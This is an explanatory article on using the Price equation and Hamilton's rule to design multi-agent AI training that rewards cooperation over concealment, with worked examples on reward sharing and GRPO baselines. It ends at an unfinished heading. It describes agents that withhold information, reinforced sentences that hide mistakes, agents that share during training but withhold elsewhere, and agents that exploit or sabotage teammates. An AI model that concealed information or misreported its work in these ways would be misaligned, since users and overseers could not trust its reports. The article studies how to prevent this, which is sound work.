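# Using multilevel selection theory to design training that rewards cooperation over concealment

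## What do the Price equation and Hamilton's rule say?

Multilevel selection theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies selection in populations divided into groups. Some individuals leave more descendants than other members of their group, and some groups leave more descendants than other groups. These two processes can favour opposing traits, and the theory's equations track both. Engineers who train teams of artificial agents face the same kind of problem. Training also copies or strengthens some behaviours at the expense of others, and engineers can choose whether to compare agents with their teammates or compare whole teams.

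Most of the theory rests on two short formulas. Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition under which helping others spreads through a population even though it reduces the helper's own reproduction. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a trait's average value in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying.

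Darwin had already noticed the puzzle behind the Price equation and Hamilton's rule. Courage and self-sacrifice should lose ground inside a tribe, but tribes rich in those qualities should do best in competition with other tribes. In a 1975 essay, quoted at length in the blog post *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011), Hamilton valued Darwin's judgement in leaving "a difficulty apparent and unresolved", and took that difficulty as his starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates the conflict with vervet monkeys' alarm calls. Selection inside each group favours monkeys that keep quiet, and so withhold information that would help the others, yet a group with many callers survives better than a group with few.

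### The vocabulary

Fitness is how much an individual or team contributes to the next generation or, in training, how strongly the procedure reinforces its behaviour. A trait is any measurable property of an agent. In the simplest case, the trait is 1 for an agent that cooperates and 0 for one that does not, so the trait's average is the share of cooperators.

An artificial agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. The designer's program gives the agent a number, called the reward, for what it did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, which is harder because each agent's reward depends on what the others are currently doing.

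Cooperation means behaviour that raises the reward of others; it is altruistic if it also lowers the agent's own. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. The usual laboratory version is the public goods game, in which players pay into a pot and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. A player who pays nothing still gets a full share, and so exploits the others. Concealment means withholding or distorting information that would benefit others. When sharing the information would lower the agent's own reward, concealing it is like paying nothing into the pot.

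### Two teams of ten

A small example is enough to show the whole theory at work. Team A has ten agents, of whom eight cooperate. Team B also has ten, of whom two cooperate. One can picture the cooperators as agents that report what they find to their teammates, and the rest as agents that use their teammates' reports and keep their own finds quiet. Every agent has the fitness

fitness = 5 + 5 × (share of cooperators in its team) − 1 if it cooperates

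and leaves that many exact copies of itself.

| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 8 | 5 | 7.4 on average |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 9 | 6 | 6.6 on average |
| Average fitness | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Copies of cooperators | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| All copies | 82 | 58 | 140 |
| Share of cooperators after | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

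The cooperators' share falls within team A and within team B but rises in the whole population, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. An agent that keeps quiet always ends up with one more copy than a cooperator on the same team, but eight of the ten cooperators are in the team where everybody does well. The average cooperator therefore ends up with 7.4 copies against 6.6 for the average non-cooperator, as the column for both teams shows.

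### Deriving the Price equation

George Price was an engineer at IBM who took up evolutionary genetics at 44 and moved to London's Galton Laboratory, where Hamilton had done his 1964 work. Price's two-page paper *Selection and Covariance* (1970) gave a formula for the change in a gene's frequency. The derivation below follows the more general version in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), simplified so that each element of the population is a single agent.

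Let agent i have the trait value zᵢ and leave wᵢ copies. Copies may differ from their originals, so let Δzᵢ be the average trait of the agent's copies minus the agent's own trait. A bar over a letter marks an average over the population. The new average trait, z̄′, weights each agent's copies by their number:

z̄′ = (average of wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)) / w̄

Now multiply both sides by w̄ and subtract w̄z̄ from both. With Δz̄ for the change z̄′ − z̄, this gives

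w̄Δz̄ = (average of wᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) + average of wᵢΔzᵢ

The expression in brackets is the ordinary statistical definition of the covariance of w and z, a quantity that is positive when agents with a high trait value tend to have high fitness. With E for "average of", the result is the Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

In the two-team example, the average of wᵢzᵢ is 74/20, or 3.7, and w̄z̄ is 7 × 0.5, or 3.5, so the covariance is 0.2. The other term is zero because the copies are exact. Dividing 0.2 by the mean fitness of 7 gives a rise of 0.029, from 50% to 52.9%.

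The covariance is the selection term and E(wΔz) is the transmission term. *Price's equation made clear* defines selection as any change that comes from shifts in the frequencies of things, and transmission as all other change. The algebra doesn't refer to genes, and Price's own illustration was a university course. If students' chances of passing depend on IQ, and their IQs stay the same during the course, the covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and the students who finish. If their IQs change, the difference also includes the transmission term. The geneticists Alan Robertson and C. C. Li had already found the covariance part in the 1960s; Frank explains that Price's new contribution was the full equation, which is exact under all conditions. It is exact because it is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and biologists dispute whether an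 identity can explain anything.

### Splitting the change between and within teams

Price remarked in 1970 that group selection needed more mathematics than the short paper gave, and supplied the extension in 1972. The trick is to use the equation twice. Let the index i stand for a team where it used to stand for an agent. Then W is the average fitness of a team's members, Z is the share of cooperators in the team, and the covariance of W and Z measures selection between teams. The remaining term contains ΔZ, the difference between a team and its own descendants. But that difference arises largely because some members of the team left more copies than others, which is selection again, one level down. So the Price equation applies inside each team as well, and substituting it there gives, for teams of equal size,

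w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + average over teams of Cov(w, z) inside the team + E(wΔz)

These are the between-team, within-team and transmission terms. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the levels in the same way, with groups instead of teams. The analysis can include more than two levels. A designer could treat departments of teams as a third level, or add a level below the agent for its parts, as geneticists do when they study genes that compete inside one organism.

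Team A is 1.2 above the mean fitness and 0.3 above the mean share of cooperators, and Team B is below both means by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.36 for each team, so the between-team term is +0.36. Within each team, cooperators have a fitness 1 lower than the others, and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-team term is −0.16. The two terms sum to 0.20, the covariance that the undivided equation gave.

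One can write each of these terms as a slope multiplied by a variance. Average team fitness rises by 4 as the share of cooperators goes from 0 to 1 (a benefit of 5 less the cost of 1), and the variance between teams is 0.09; 4 × 0.09 is 0.36. Inside a team the slope is −1 and the variance 0.16. The slopes belong to the task and the scoring. The variances depend on who is on which team. Together they make up the total variance of the trait, 0.25, and the fraction of it that lies between teams is the quantity R:

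R = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

A larger R puts more of the variation where cooperation pays and less of it where cooperation loses.

### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton came at the same problem from the side of the individual. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, proposed to charge every effect on reproduction to the individual that causes it. Take an animal's own reproduction, strip out all the help and harm it received from neighbours, then add the effects that it has on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by its relatedness to the animal concerned: one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-eighth for a cousin. Hamilton called the total inclusive fitness. An altruistic act raises it only if the gain to others is more than 1/r times the loss to the altruist, where r is the relatedness. Rearranged, that is the familiar form of Hamilton's rule:

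rb > c

where b is the benefit to others and c the cost to the helper. In the model an animal should give up its life to save more than two brothers, or more than eight first cousins. Hamilton had stated the same criterion in an earlier letter to a journal. The idea had forerunners too: Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, quotes the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who asked in 1930 how caterpillars could have evolved a foul taste when the one that a predator tastes almost always dies. Fisher's answer was that the predator then leaves the caterpillar's brothers and sisters alone.

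In his closing pages, Hamilton works through the case of a bird's alarm call, which makes the caller a little more conspicuous but greatly reduces the risk to a neighbour that had not noticed the predator. He adds in a footnote that the call may warn hundreds of birds in a flock, but the predator would hardly have surprised more than one of them. For shared information, b is therefore the change in fitness that the information causes, however many agents receive it.

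To apply the rule to the two teams one has to separate what a cooperator does to itself from what it does to others. A single cooperator raises the share of cooperators in its team by one-tenth, and so raises the fitness of every member by 0.5. One of those members is the cooperator. It pays 1 and gets 0.5 back, a net cost of 0.5, and its nine teammates gain 4.5 between them. Written with z for the agent's own trait and z* for the average trait of its teammates, the fitness formula becomes

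w = 5 − 0.5z + 4.5z*

This is the same formula as before, with the terms rearranged. Putting it into the Price equation, with exact copies, leads straight to Hamilton's rule:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) = −0.5 Var(z) + 4.5 Cov(z*, z) = Var(z) × (4.5r − 0.5)

where r is Cov(z*, z) / Var(z). The variance cannot be negative, so the share of cooperators rises exactly when 4.5r exceeds 0.5. Frank gives the general argument, which is due to the biologist David Queller. There the cost and the benefit are the slopes of a statistical regression of fitness on the individual's trait and on its neighbours' trait.

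The derivation also changes what relatedness means. In 1964, r measured shared ancestry. In the formula above, it is a regression slope that measures how much more similar in the trait an agent is to its teammates, excluding itself, than two randomly chosen agents are to each other. Frank credits the change to a 1970 paper in which Hamilton rebuilt the theory on Price's equation. Ancestry is the most common cause of this similarity in nature, but Birch and Okasha (2015) list others, including genes that move between microbes and "green-beard" genes, whose carriers recognise and help one another. Artificial agents have no family tree in the ordinary sense, so only the statistical definition is of much use for them.

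When a trait is either 0 or 1, one can find r by counting. In the example, a cooperator's teammates are on average 64.4% cooperators, and a non-cooperator's are 35.6%. The difference, 0.289, is r. Then rb is 0.289 × 4.5, or 1.3, which exceeds the cost of 0.5 by 0.8. Multiplying this surplus by the trait's variance of 0.25 gives 0.20 again.

The same calculation also sets a limit on concealment. An agent that keeps a find to itself gains 0.5, and its teammates lose 4.5. Hamilton worked out limits for selfishness as well as altruism, and concluded that siblings should take something from one another only if they can use at least half of it. In general, the taker must be able to use at least a fraction r of what the others lose. The agent here gains one-ninth (0.111) of what its teammates lose, which is less than the r of 0.289, so selection works against concealment.

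### Two measures of likeness

R and r are easy to confuse because both rise when similar agents are grouped together, but only R counts the actor as a member of the group it benefits. Pepper's *Relatedness in trait group models of social evolution* distinguishes "whole-group" traits, which affect every member including the actor, from "other-only" traits, which affect only the other members. R is the relatedness for whole-group traits, and r is the relatedness for other-only traits.

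The conversion between them takes one line. In a team of n, the share of cooperators is the agent's own trait plus n − 1 times the average trait of its teammates, all divided by n. Taking the regression of each part on the agent's own trait gives R = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, and solving for r,

r = (nR − 1) / (n − 1)

With n = 10 and R = 0.36, this is 2.6/9, the 0.289 found by counting. Hamilton's 1975 essay contains the same relation in another form, which Khan retells in *Innate social aptitudes of man*. Hamilton used F for the correlation between two members of a group and found that the variance between groups is the total variance times (1 − F + nF)/n. He concluded that altruism spreads if the gain to the rest of the group, divided by the altruist's loss, exceeds 1/F. F is the r of the two-team example, where the gain divided by the loss is 9 and 1/r is about 3.5, so the condition is met.

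If teams form at random from a large population, r is zero, but R is 1/n on average because each agent is always on its own team. Suppose the teams had four members instead of ten, with the same fitness formula. A cooperator would give up 1 and get back a quarter of the 5 it produces, or 1.25. Cooperation would then spread even in random teams, and by the definition above it would no longer be altruistic, although a free rider would still do better than its teammates.

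Moving cooperators between teams A and B, with everything else in the example unchanged, shows how far the result depends on the grouping:

| Cooperators in A and in B | R | r | Between-team term | Within-team term | Share of cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.25 | 46.4% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | +0.16 | −0.21 | 49.3% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 | +0.36 | −0.16 | 52.9% |
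| 10 and 0 | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | 64.3% |

(The between-team term equals R here only because the slope of 4 and the variance of 0.25 happen to multiply to 1.)

The case of seven and three shows why R and r must each be paired with the right benefit and cost. R goes with the full benefit of 5 and the full cost of 1, and cooperation declines because 0.16 × 5 is 0.8, which is less than 1. Pairing r with the benefit to others and the net cost gives the same prediction, because 0.067 × 4.5 is 0.3, which is less than 0.5. Multiplying R by the benefit to others gives 0.72, and comparing that with the net cost of 0.5 would wrongly predict that cooperation spreads.

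With five cooperators on each team, r is negative. A cooperator has four cooperating teammates out of nine and a non-cooperator has five, so agents are slightly less like their teammates than like the population as a whole. Hamilton and Price each concluded that negative relatedness can favor spite, which means harming oneself in order to harm others more. Frank explains that this is because a negative r times a negative benefit is positive. If five agents on each team carried a trait for sabotage, an act that harmed the saboteur by 0.1 and its teammates by 2 in total would become more common.

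### One change, two accounts

Both accounts give 0.20 for the two-team example. In the group-selection account, it is 0.36 − 0.16, the gain between teams minus the loss within them. In the kin-selection account, it is 0.25 × (1.3 − 0.5), where 1.3 is the benefit weighted by relatedness and 0.5 is the cost. Each calculation is a rearrangement of the other, so no further fact about the agents could decide between them. *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (Queller, 2011) describes kin selection as a process that can be accounted for in several ways, including multilevel selection. Even within the kin-selection account, the 4.5 can stand for either what one cooperator gives to its teammates or what one agent receives when all its teammates cooperate.

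Biologists took a long time to see it this way, and some still argue about the labels. Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, describe their field as in "theoretical disarray" and trace part of the trouble to the rejection of group selection in the 1960s. Hamilton's 1975 essay had used the Price equation to analyze selection at both levels together, but readers drew opposite conclusions from it. According to *Hamilton on group/kin selection*, Richard Dawkins quoted the essay to suggest that Hamilton rejected group selection, while Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson cited it as evidence that he had come to accept it. The essay treats kinship as "just one way of getting positive regression" and recommends speaking of group selection wherever there are plainly groups. Frank finds almost no disagreement over outcomes, since the rival approaches usually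 give roughly the same predictions for a given biological problem.

Both accounts are still useful because they suit different cases. Hamilton pointed out that relatedness makes sense even where no groups are visible, as in a population whose members stay near their birthplace. The same would hold for agents that roam a shared environment and meet whoever is close by. These agents have an r, but they have no R because they have no teams. Where teams exist and the designer scores them, the between-team and within-team terms correspond more directly to things the designer can change.

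Either way, the result covers a single round of copying. The Price equation gives a new average, but applying it again requires new covariances, which depend on what happens to the teams in the meantime. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps putting cooperators together. If the descendants of team A and team B stay apart and keep the same fitness formula, the share of cooperators climbs to about 60% after five rounds, then falls towards zero, because the share of non-cooperators grows inside both teams in every round. If the designer shuffles all the descendants into new random teams of ten after the first round, r drops to about zero and the share of cooperators starts falling at once, from 52.9% to about 51.1% on average.

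## Do the same equations hold for agents trained by reward?

The Price equation needs a population, a trait and a count of the copies each member leaves. Some training methods copy whole policies and discard others, so they supply all three and the equation applies directly. Most agents, however, learn by gradient methods, which make many small adjustments to a single network. Nothing reproduces in such a run, so the link to selection must be derived.

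### Methods that copy policies

In evolutionary training, a program scores each policy in a population, copies the better ones with small random changes and drops the rest. Population-based training combines this with ordinary learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained between 10 and 80 game-playing networks in parallel. Every so often, the program replaced the weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) of a network in the bottom 20% by reward with those of a network drawn from the top 20%. It then changed the copied hyperparameters slightly at random.

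Suppose 40 networks go through this step at the same moment. The bottom eight leave no copies, the middle 24 leave one each, and the top eight leave two each on average. Mean fitness is 1, and the selection term becomes

Cov(w, z) = 0.2 × (average trait of the top eight − average trait of the bottom eight)

If six of the top eight cooperate and two of the bottom eight do, the share of cooperators rises by 10 percentage points.

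The transmission term, E(wΔz), is much larger here than in most of biology, because each network trained for one to ten million steps between copying events and its copies inherited everything it had learned. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls this heritable learning and contrasts it with designs that pass on only the starting weights, where selection favours networks that are good at learning. In population-based training, the transmission term contains all the gradient learning, so copying could favour cooperative networks while the learning between copying events makes every network less cooperative.

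Copies count towards fitness whether they result from skill or luck. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, where they applied the method to eight language models at a time. Their test scores were noisy, so they replaced a model only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best one by a set margin. On all four benchmarks, the population did better on average than eight separate runs with the same computing budget.

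Evolution strategies resemble gradient learning more closely, because only one network is kept after each round. The program makes randomly perturbed versions of the network's weights, scores them, and moves the weights by the sum of the perturbations, each multiplied by its normalised reward. If the normalised rewards average zero, that sum is proportional to the covariance of reward and perturbation, which is Price's selection term with the weights as the traits. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes such a search over billions of weights, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that a population of 30 was enough to fine-tune a language model.

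### Gradient learning as selection among actions

In gradient learning, the population consists of the actions that one policy might take, each as common as it is probable. Let π(a) be the probability of action a and u(a) the reward it brings on average. The expected reward is ū, the sum of π(a)u(a) over all actions. A policy-gradient method changes each parameter θ in proportion to the slope of ū:

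∂ū/∂θ = Σ u(a) ∂π(a)/∂θ

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Writing g(a) for ∂log π(a)/∂θ, one can therefore replace ∂π(a)/∂θ with π(a)g(a):

∂ū/∂θ = Σ π(a) u(a) g(a) = E(ug)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a change in θ can raise some only by lowering others, and the average of g is zero. E(ug) is therefore the covariance of u and g, and with α for the step size the expected update is

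Δθ = α Cov(u, g)

This has the form of Price's selection term, with reward as fitness, but it gives the change in a parameter, whereas the Price equation gives the change in an average trait. The two can be related using a softmax policy, which assigns each action a number called a logit and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that number. If θ is the logit of action a, then g is 1 − π(a) when the agent takes that action and −π(a) otherwise. The covariance is then π(a)(u(a) − ū), where u(a) − ū is the action's advantage, the amount by which it does better than the policy's average.

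The ordinary gradient adds this amount to the logit, although π(a)(u(a) − ū) is what selection would add to the probability. The natural gradient corrects the mismatch. It measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, and for a softmax policy this removes the factor π(a), so each logit changes by α times the advantage. The new probability is then

π′(a) = π(a) e^(αu(a)) / Σ π(b) e^(αu(b))

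which is the old share times fitness, divided by mean fitness. An action "leaves" e^(αu) copies. In the limit of small steps, with α absorbed into the unit of time, the formula becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(u(a) − ū)

Suppose an agent can share a discovery with its team, hint at it or keep quiet, and the designer has given sharing the highest reward.

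| | Share | Hint | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reward | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Advantage (average reward 3.6) | +2.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Rate of change, natural gradient | +0.24 | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Rate of change, ordinary gradient | +0.040 | +0.083 | −0.122 |

Sharing gains probability twice as fast as hinting under the replicator equation, but only half as fast under the ordinary gradient, even though its advantage is six times as large. The ordinary gradient has an extra factor, π(a), that slows the growth of rare actions. The agent still ends up choosing the best action, but a cooperative act it seldom tries will spread more slowly than the replicator equation predicts.

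In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues showed how much this can matter when circumstances change. Their learner played a coin-matching game against an opponent that chose heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails after that. With a useless third action added, the ordinary gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, an algorithm that uses the update formula above. Hennes and colleagues then changed one line of the policy-gradient method to obtain the replicator form in neural networks. According to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), PPO, a widely used training algorithm, also has this form in the limit of small steps, except that a second network has to estimate the fitness of each action.

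Frank fits all these methods into one formula. In the Price equation, the selection term is a slope multiplied by the variance in a population. A single network has no population, so the algorithm's designer chooses a substitute, such as a constant for the ordinary gradient. Frank explicitly presents the formula as mathematical structure, not as an empirical hypothesis, so rewriting an algorithm in Price's terms predicts nothing by itself. Predictions come from asking what varies and what the program compares it with.

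| Method | Population | Team | Fitness | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary training | Policies | Policies that act together | Number of copies | Copied weights with random changes |
| Population-based training | Networks in training | Networks that act together | Number of copies | Copied weights, including what they have learned |
| Evolution strategies | Perturbed versions of one network | Versions that act together | Normalised reward | Weighted sum of the perturbations |
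| Policy gradient | Possible actions of a policy | Actions that agents take in the same episode | Reward, through e^(αu) | Adjusted weights of the same network |

A designer can also combine these methods. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) treats learning as evolution among the strategies inside one agent, so selection between learning agents adds a second level. Selection between teams would add a third.

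### Where the match breaks down

The derivation gave every action its own logit. In a neural network, one weight affects many actions in many situations, so reinforcing an action in one place changes behaviour elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning under label A only. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were identical.

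Whether this fall counts as selection or transmission depends on which population we choose. If the population is Alice and Bob, it is selection, because the character that earned the reward also refuses under label B. If the population is the sampled answers, it is entirely transmission, because no answer under label B received a score. In an ordinary model nobody has a list of the characters, so we can only use the second population. A team could learn to share information on its training tasks and withhold it elsewhere, and the covariance measured during training would be the same as if it shared everywhere.

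Teammates may also share weights. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language models both with separate networks and with one network that played every role under different instructions. In a simultaneous game, the relatedness (r) that enters the update is zero even for agents that share a network, although they resemble clones, whose relatedness is 1. This is because a policy gradient learns from differences between sampled actions, and each agent samples separately, so one agent's random choice does not predict its teammate's. If training credits each action only with the reward of the agent that took it, agents that share a network can learn to exploit one another.

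Credit is often much coarser than that. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for language models, computes one advantage for a whole response and applies it equally to every token, or word fragment (*MemCalib*, 2026). A sentence that hides a mistake gets the same reinforcement as the correct answer beside it. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Over many samples, the effect on such sentences should average out unless they regularly appear in successful responses.

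Another difficulty is that the other agents are learning too. Galstyan (2018), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, derived replicator equations for several Q-learners, agents that keep a running estimate of each action's reward and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Each agent has its own equation, but the rewards in it depend on what all the others currently do. Random exploration adds a term that makes every policy more random. Galstyan finds no direct counterpart for this term in population biology, though it works somewhat like mutation.

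In Galstyan's simulations, the agents generally followed the equations as long as the learning rate was suitably small. Mintz and Fu's agents departed from them at high learning rates. In their public goods game, each contribution cost the giver 1 and returned 0.9 to each of the five players, so keeping one's money always paid 0.1 more. Galstyan's steady-state formula gives a contribution rate of about 45% for the amount of exploration they used, but the agents contributed 85% of the time. Mintz and Fu attribute this to the other players' choices, which determine most of an agent's payoff and so obscure the small gain from defecting. In *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games*, however, Huang, Cao and Wang (2020) found that reinforcement learners cooperated more than agents using two rules that involve no learning in weak dilemmas, but less in strong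 ones.

### The choice of baseline

Most training programs subtract a baseline, usually an average, from rewards to reduce noise. A baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the expected update unchanged, because a constant has zero covariance with everything. The average reward of the agent's own team depends partly on the agent's action, so subtracting it can change the expected update.

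Suppose the program subtracts the team's average from each member's reward. Every team then has an average score of zero, so W no longer varies and the between-team term Cov(W, Z) vanishes. The differences between teammates remain. If the program instead gives each member the team's average reward, teammates all score the same and the within-team term vanishes. For teams A and B from the earlier example, with eight and two cooperators out of ten, the scores are:

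| Score | Cooperator in A | Non-cooperator in A | Cooperator in B | Non-cooperator in B | Covariance with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward minus average of all agents | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.20 |
| Own reward minus team average | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.16 |
| Team average minus average of all agents | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.36 |

Scoring agents against their teammates thus selects against cooperation whenever free riders do better than cooperators on the same team, no matter how much the team gains from cooperation.

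When gradient learners choose independently, training depends on how each agent's choice changes its own score. In the ten-agent task, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 0.5 and raises the team's average by 0.4. Cooperating therefore changes the agent's score by −0.5 if the baseline is constant, by −0.9 if the baseline is the team's average, and by +0.4 if the score is the team's average. The constant baseline favoured cooperation in the table only because cooperators were concentrated in team A, and independent choices are not clustered in this way.

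The behavior GRPO rewards therefore depends on its comparison group. In its basic form, GRPO samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. When Feng and colleagues apply this to a team, each attempt by the whole team receives one reward, and every output by every member gets the resulting advantage. This compares teams and has no within-team term. Their refinement computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent, which made training more stable and raised average scores by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search. It doesn't set teammates against each other, because it compares the rewards for a searcher's outputs with those for the same searcher's outputs in other attempts.

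Small changes to the grouping can bring the within-team term back. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) describes teams in which several agents propose solutions and another combines them. In mathematics, each proposer has its own comparison group across eight attempts, but in programming, all proposers for a problem share one group, so teammates are compared with each other. Sharing a group is harmless if teammates receive the same reward, but with individual rewards a proposer could raise its relative score by making a teammate's solution worse. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) normalises over the whole batch instead of using GRPO's groups, because an agent's input depends on what its teammates have just written, and two attempts at the same problem soon stop being comparable. With individual rewards, normalising over the batch keeps both the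 between-team and the within-team term.

When whole teams are compared, the effect of one agent's choice is harder to detect in larger teams. If all ten agents in the example cooperate at random half the time, one agent's choice moves the team's average by 0.4, while the choices of the other nine make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. In a team of 100, the figures are 0.04 and 0.2, so training would need about eleven times as many episodes to detect the effect of a single agent's cooperation equally well.

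## How much reward must teammates share before cooperation pays?

A designer can score agents on their own rewards, on the team's average, or on any mixture of the two. Let s be the fraction of each agent's reward that the program replaces with the team average. An agent with reward w, on a team whose average is W, then receives

w′ = (1 − s)w + sW

Sharing redistributes reward within a team, so the team's average is still W and the between-team term doesn't change. The gap between an agent and its team's average shrinks from w − W to (1 − s)(w − W), and the within-team term shrinks by the same factor. For teams A and B, with eight and two cooperators, sharing half the reward leaves the between-team term at +0.36 and halves the within-team term from −0.16 to −0.08.

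### The threshold

Suppose that cooperation produces a public good worth B × (share of cooperators) to every member of the team, and that each cooperator pays C. The slope of fitness is then B − C between teams and −C within them. With each slope multiplied by its fraction of the variance, R or 1 − R, cooperation spreads if

R(B − C) > (1 − s)(1 − R)C

Solving for s gives the threshold:

s > (C − RB) / (C(1 − R))

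When RB exceeds C, the right-hand side is negative and cooperation spreads without any sharing, as in teams A and B. If the teams instead had seven and three cooperators, R would be 0.16 and agents would have to share 24% of their rewards for cooperation to spread. In teams of ten formed at random, they would have to share 56%.

Random teams have an R of 1/n on average, which simplifies the threshold to (n − B/C)/(n − 1). Gradient learners that choose independently face the same threshold. An agent that cooperates changes its own reward by B/n − C and the team's average by (B − C)/n, and the mixture of the two turns positive at exactly this s. With B = 2 and C = 1:

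| Team size | Threshold for s | Weight on a teammate's reward at the threshold | Gain in own score from cooperating, at s = 1 | Episodes needed to detect that gain (team of 4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.125 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.063 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.016 | 21 |

(The last column assumes that every agent cooperates at random half the time.)

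### Why large teams need so much sharing

The thresholds look forbidding for large teams, but this is partly because s measures a share of the average. In a team of 64 with s = 0.5, an agent keeps about half of its own reward and receives less than 1% of any one teammate's. The ratio of those two amounts is the weight in the table's third column:

a = s / (n − (n − 1)s)

Cooperating increases an agent's reward if ab > c, where a is the weight its reward gives to teammates' rewards, b is their total gain, and c is the agent's net cost. This is Hamilton's rule with a in place of relatedness. As the team grows from 4 to 64, the minimum weight needed for cooperation rises only from 0.33 to 0.49. It never exceeds C/B, which is 0.5 here, where C is the agent's cost before it receives its share of the benefit and B is the total benefit to the team.

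Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, got the same numbers with a different method. They add a fraction α of the whole group's total reward to each player's own reward, and look for the smallest α at which no player gains by deviating from the best collective outcome. For the public goods game with C = 1, this α is (1 − B/n)/(B − 1), which is 0.5 for four players and 0.97 for 64 when B is 2. A player counts its own reward 1 + α times and everyone else's α times, so a is α/(1 + α), which is again 0.33 for four players and 0.49 for 64.

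They also found games in which no finite α is enough, including a tragedy of the commons, where players draw on a shared resource. When players can vary their use continuously, a player who takes slightly more than the amount best for the group gains something while barely harming the group. Only full sharing removes that incentive completely, although partial sharing can make the remaining overuse small.

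The effect of team size on the threshold also depends on who benefits. The table holds B fixed, as if a find were worth 2 in total and the team divided it, but information can be useful to every teammate at once. If a report costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each member, however many there are, the threshold falls from 0.67 in a team of four to 0.51 in a team of 64, and the gain from cooperating at full sharing rises from 0.25 to 0.48. In Mintz and Fu's five-player public goods game, sharing just over 12.5% would have made contributing the better choice. As with Hamilton's alarm calls, though, a report benefits only teammates who would otherwise have done worse.

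If an agent's cooperation benefits only some teammates, the designer can transfer less reward by giving the agent a share of only those teammates' rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear program to find the largest part of their rewards that players can keep while cooperation remains their best choice whatever the others do. In one of its games, players form a ring, and cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the next player's by 3. If players divide what they give up equally among everyone else, they can keep 60% of their rewards in a ring of three, but less than 5% in a ring of 64. If each player transfers reward only to the player whose choice affects it, everyone can keep 75% in a ring of any size. By the same reasoning, a search agent whose reports go to a single writing agent needs a share of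 only that agent's reward.

Dividing the population into smaller teams is a coarser way to do this. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) models teams as separate groups of learners, each with its own shared reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) varies the number and size of such teams and has teammates share equally, so s is 1 inside a team and 0 outside it. Teams encourage cooperation only if they contain enough of the beneficiaries. If a public good with B = 2 and C = 1 benefits 64 agents equally, cooperating in a team of m agents with full sharing raises an agent's reward only when m × 2/64 exceeds 1, so the team needs more than 32 agents.

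### What sharing costs

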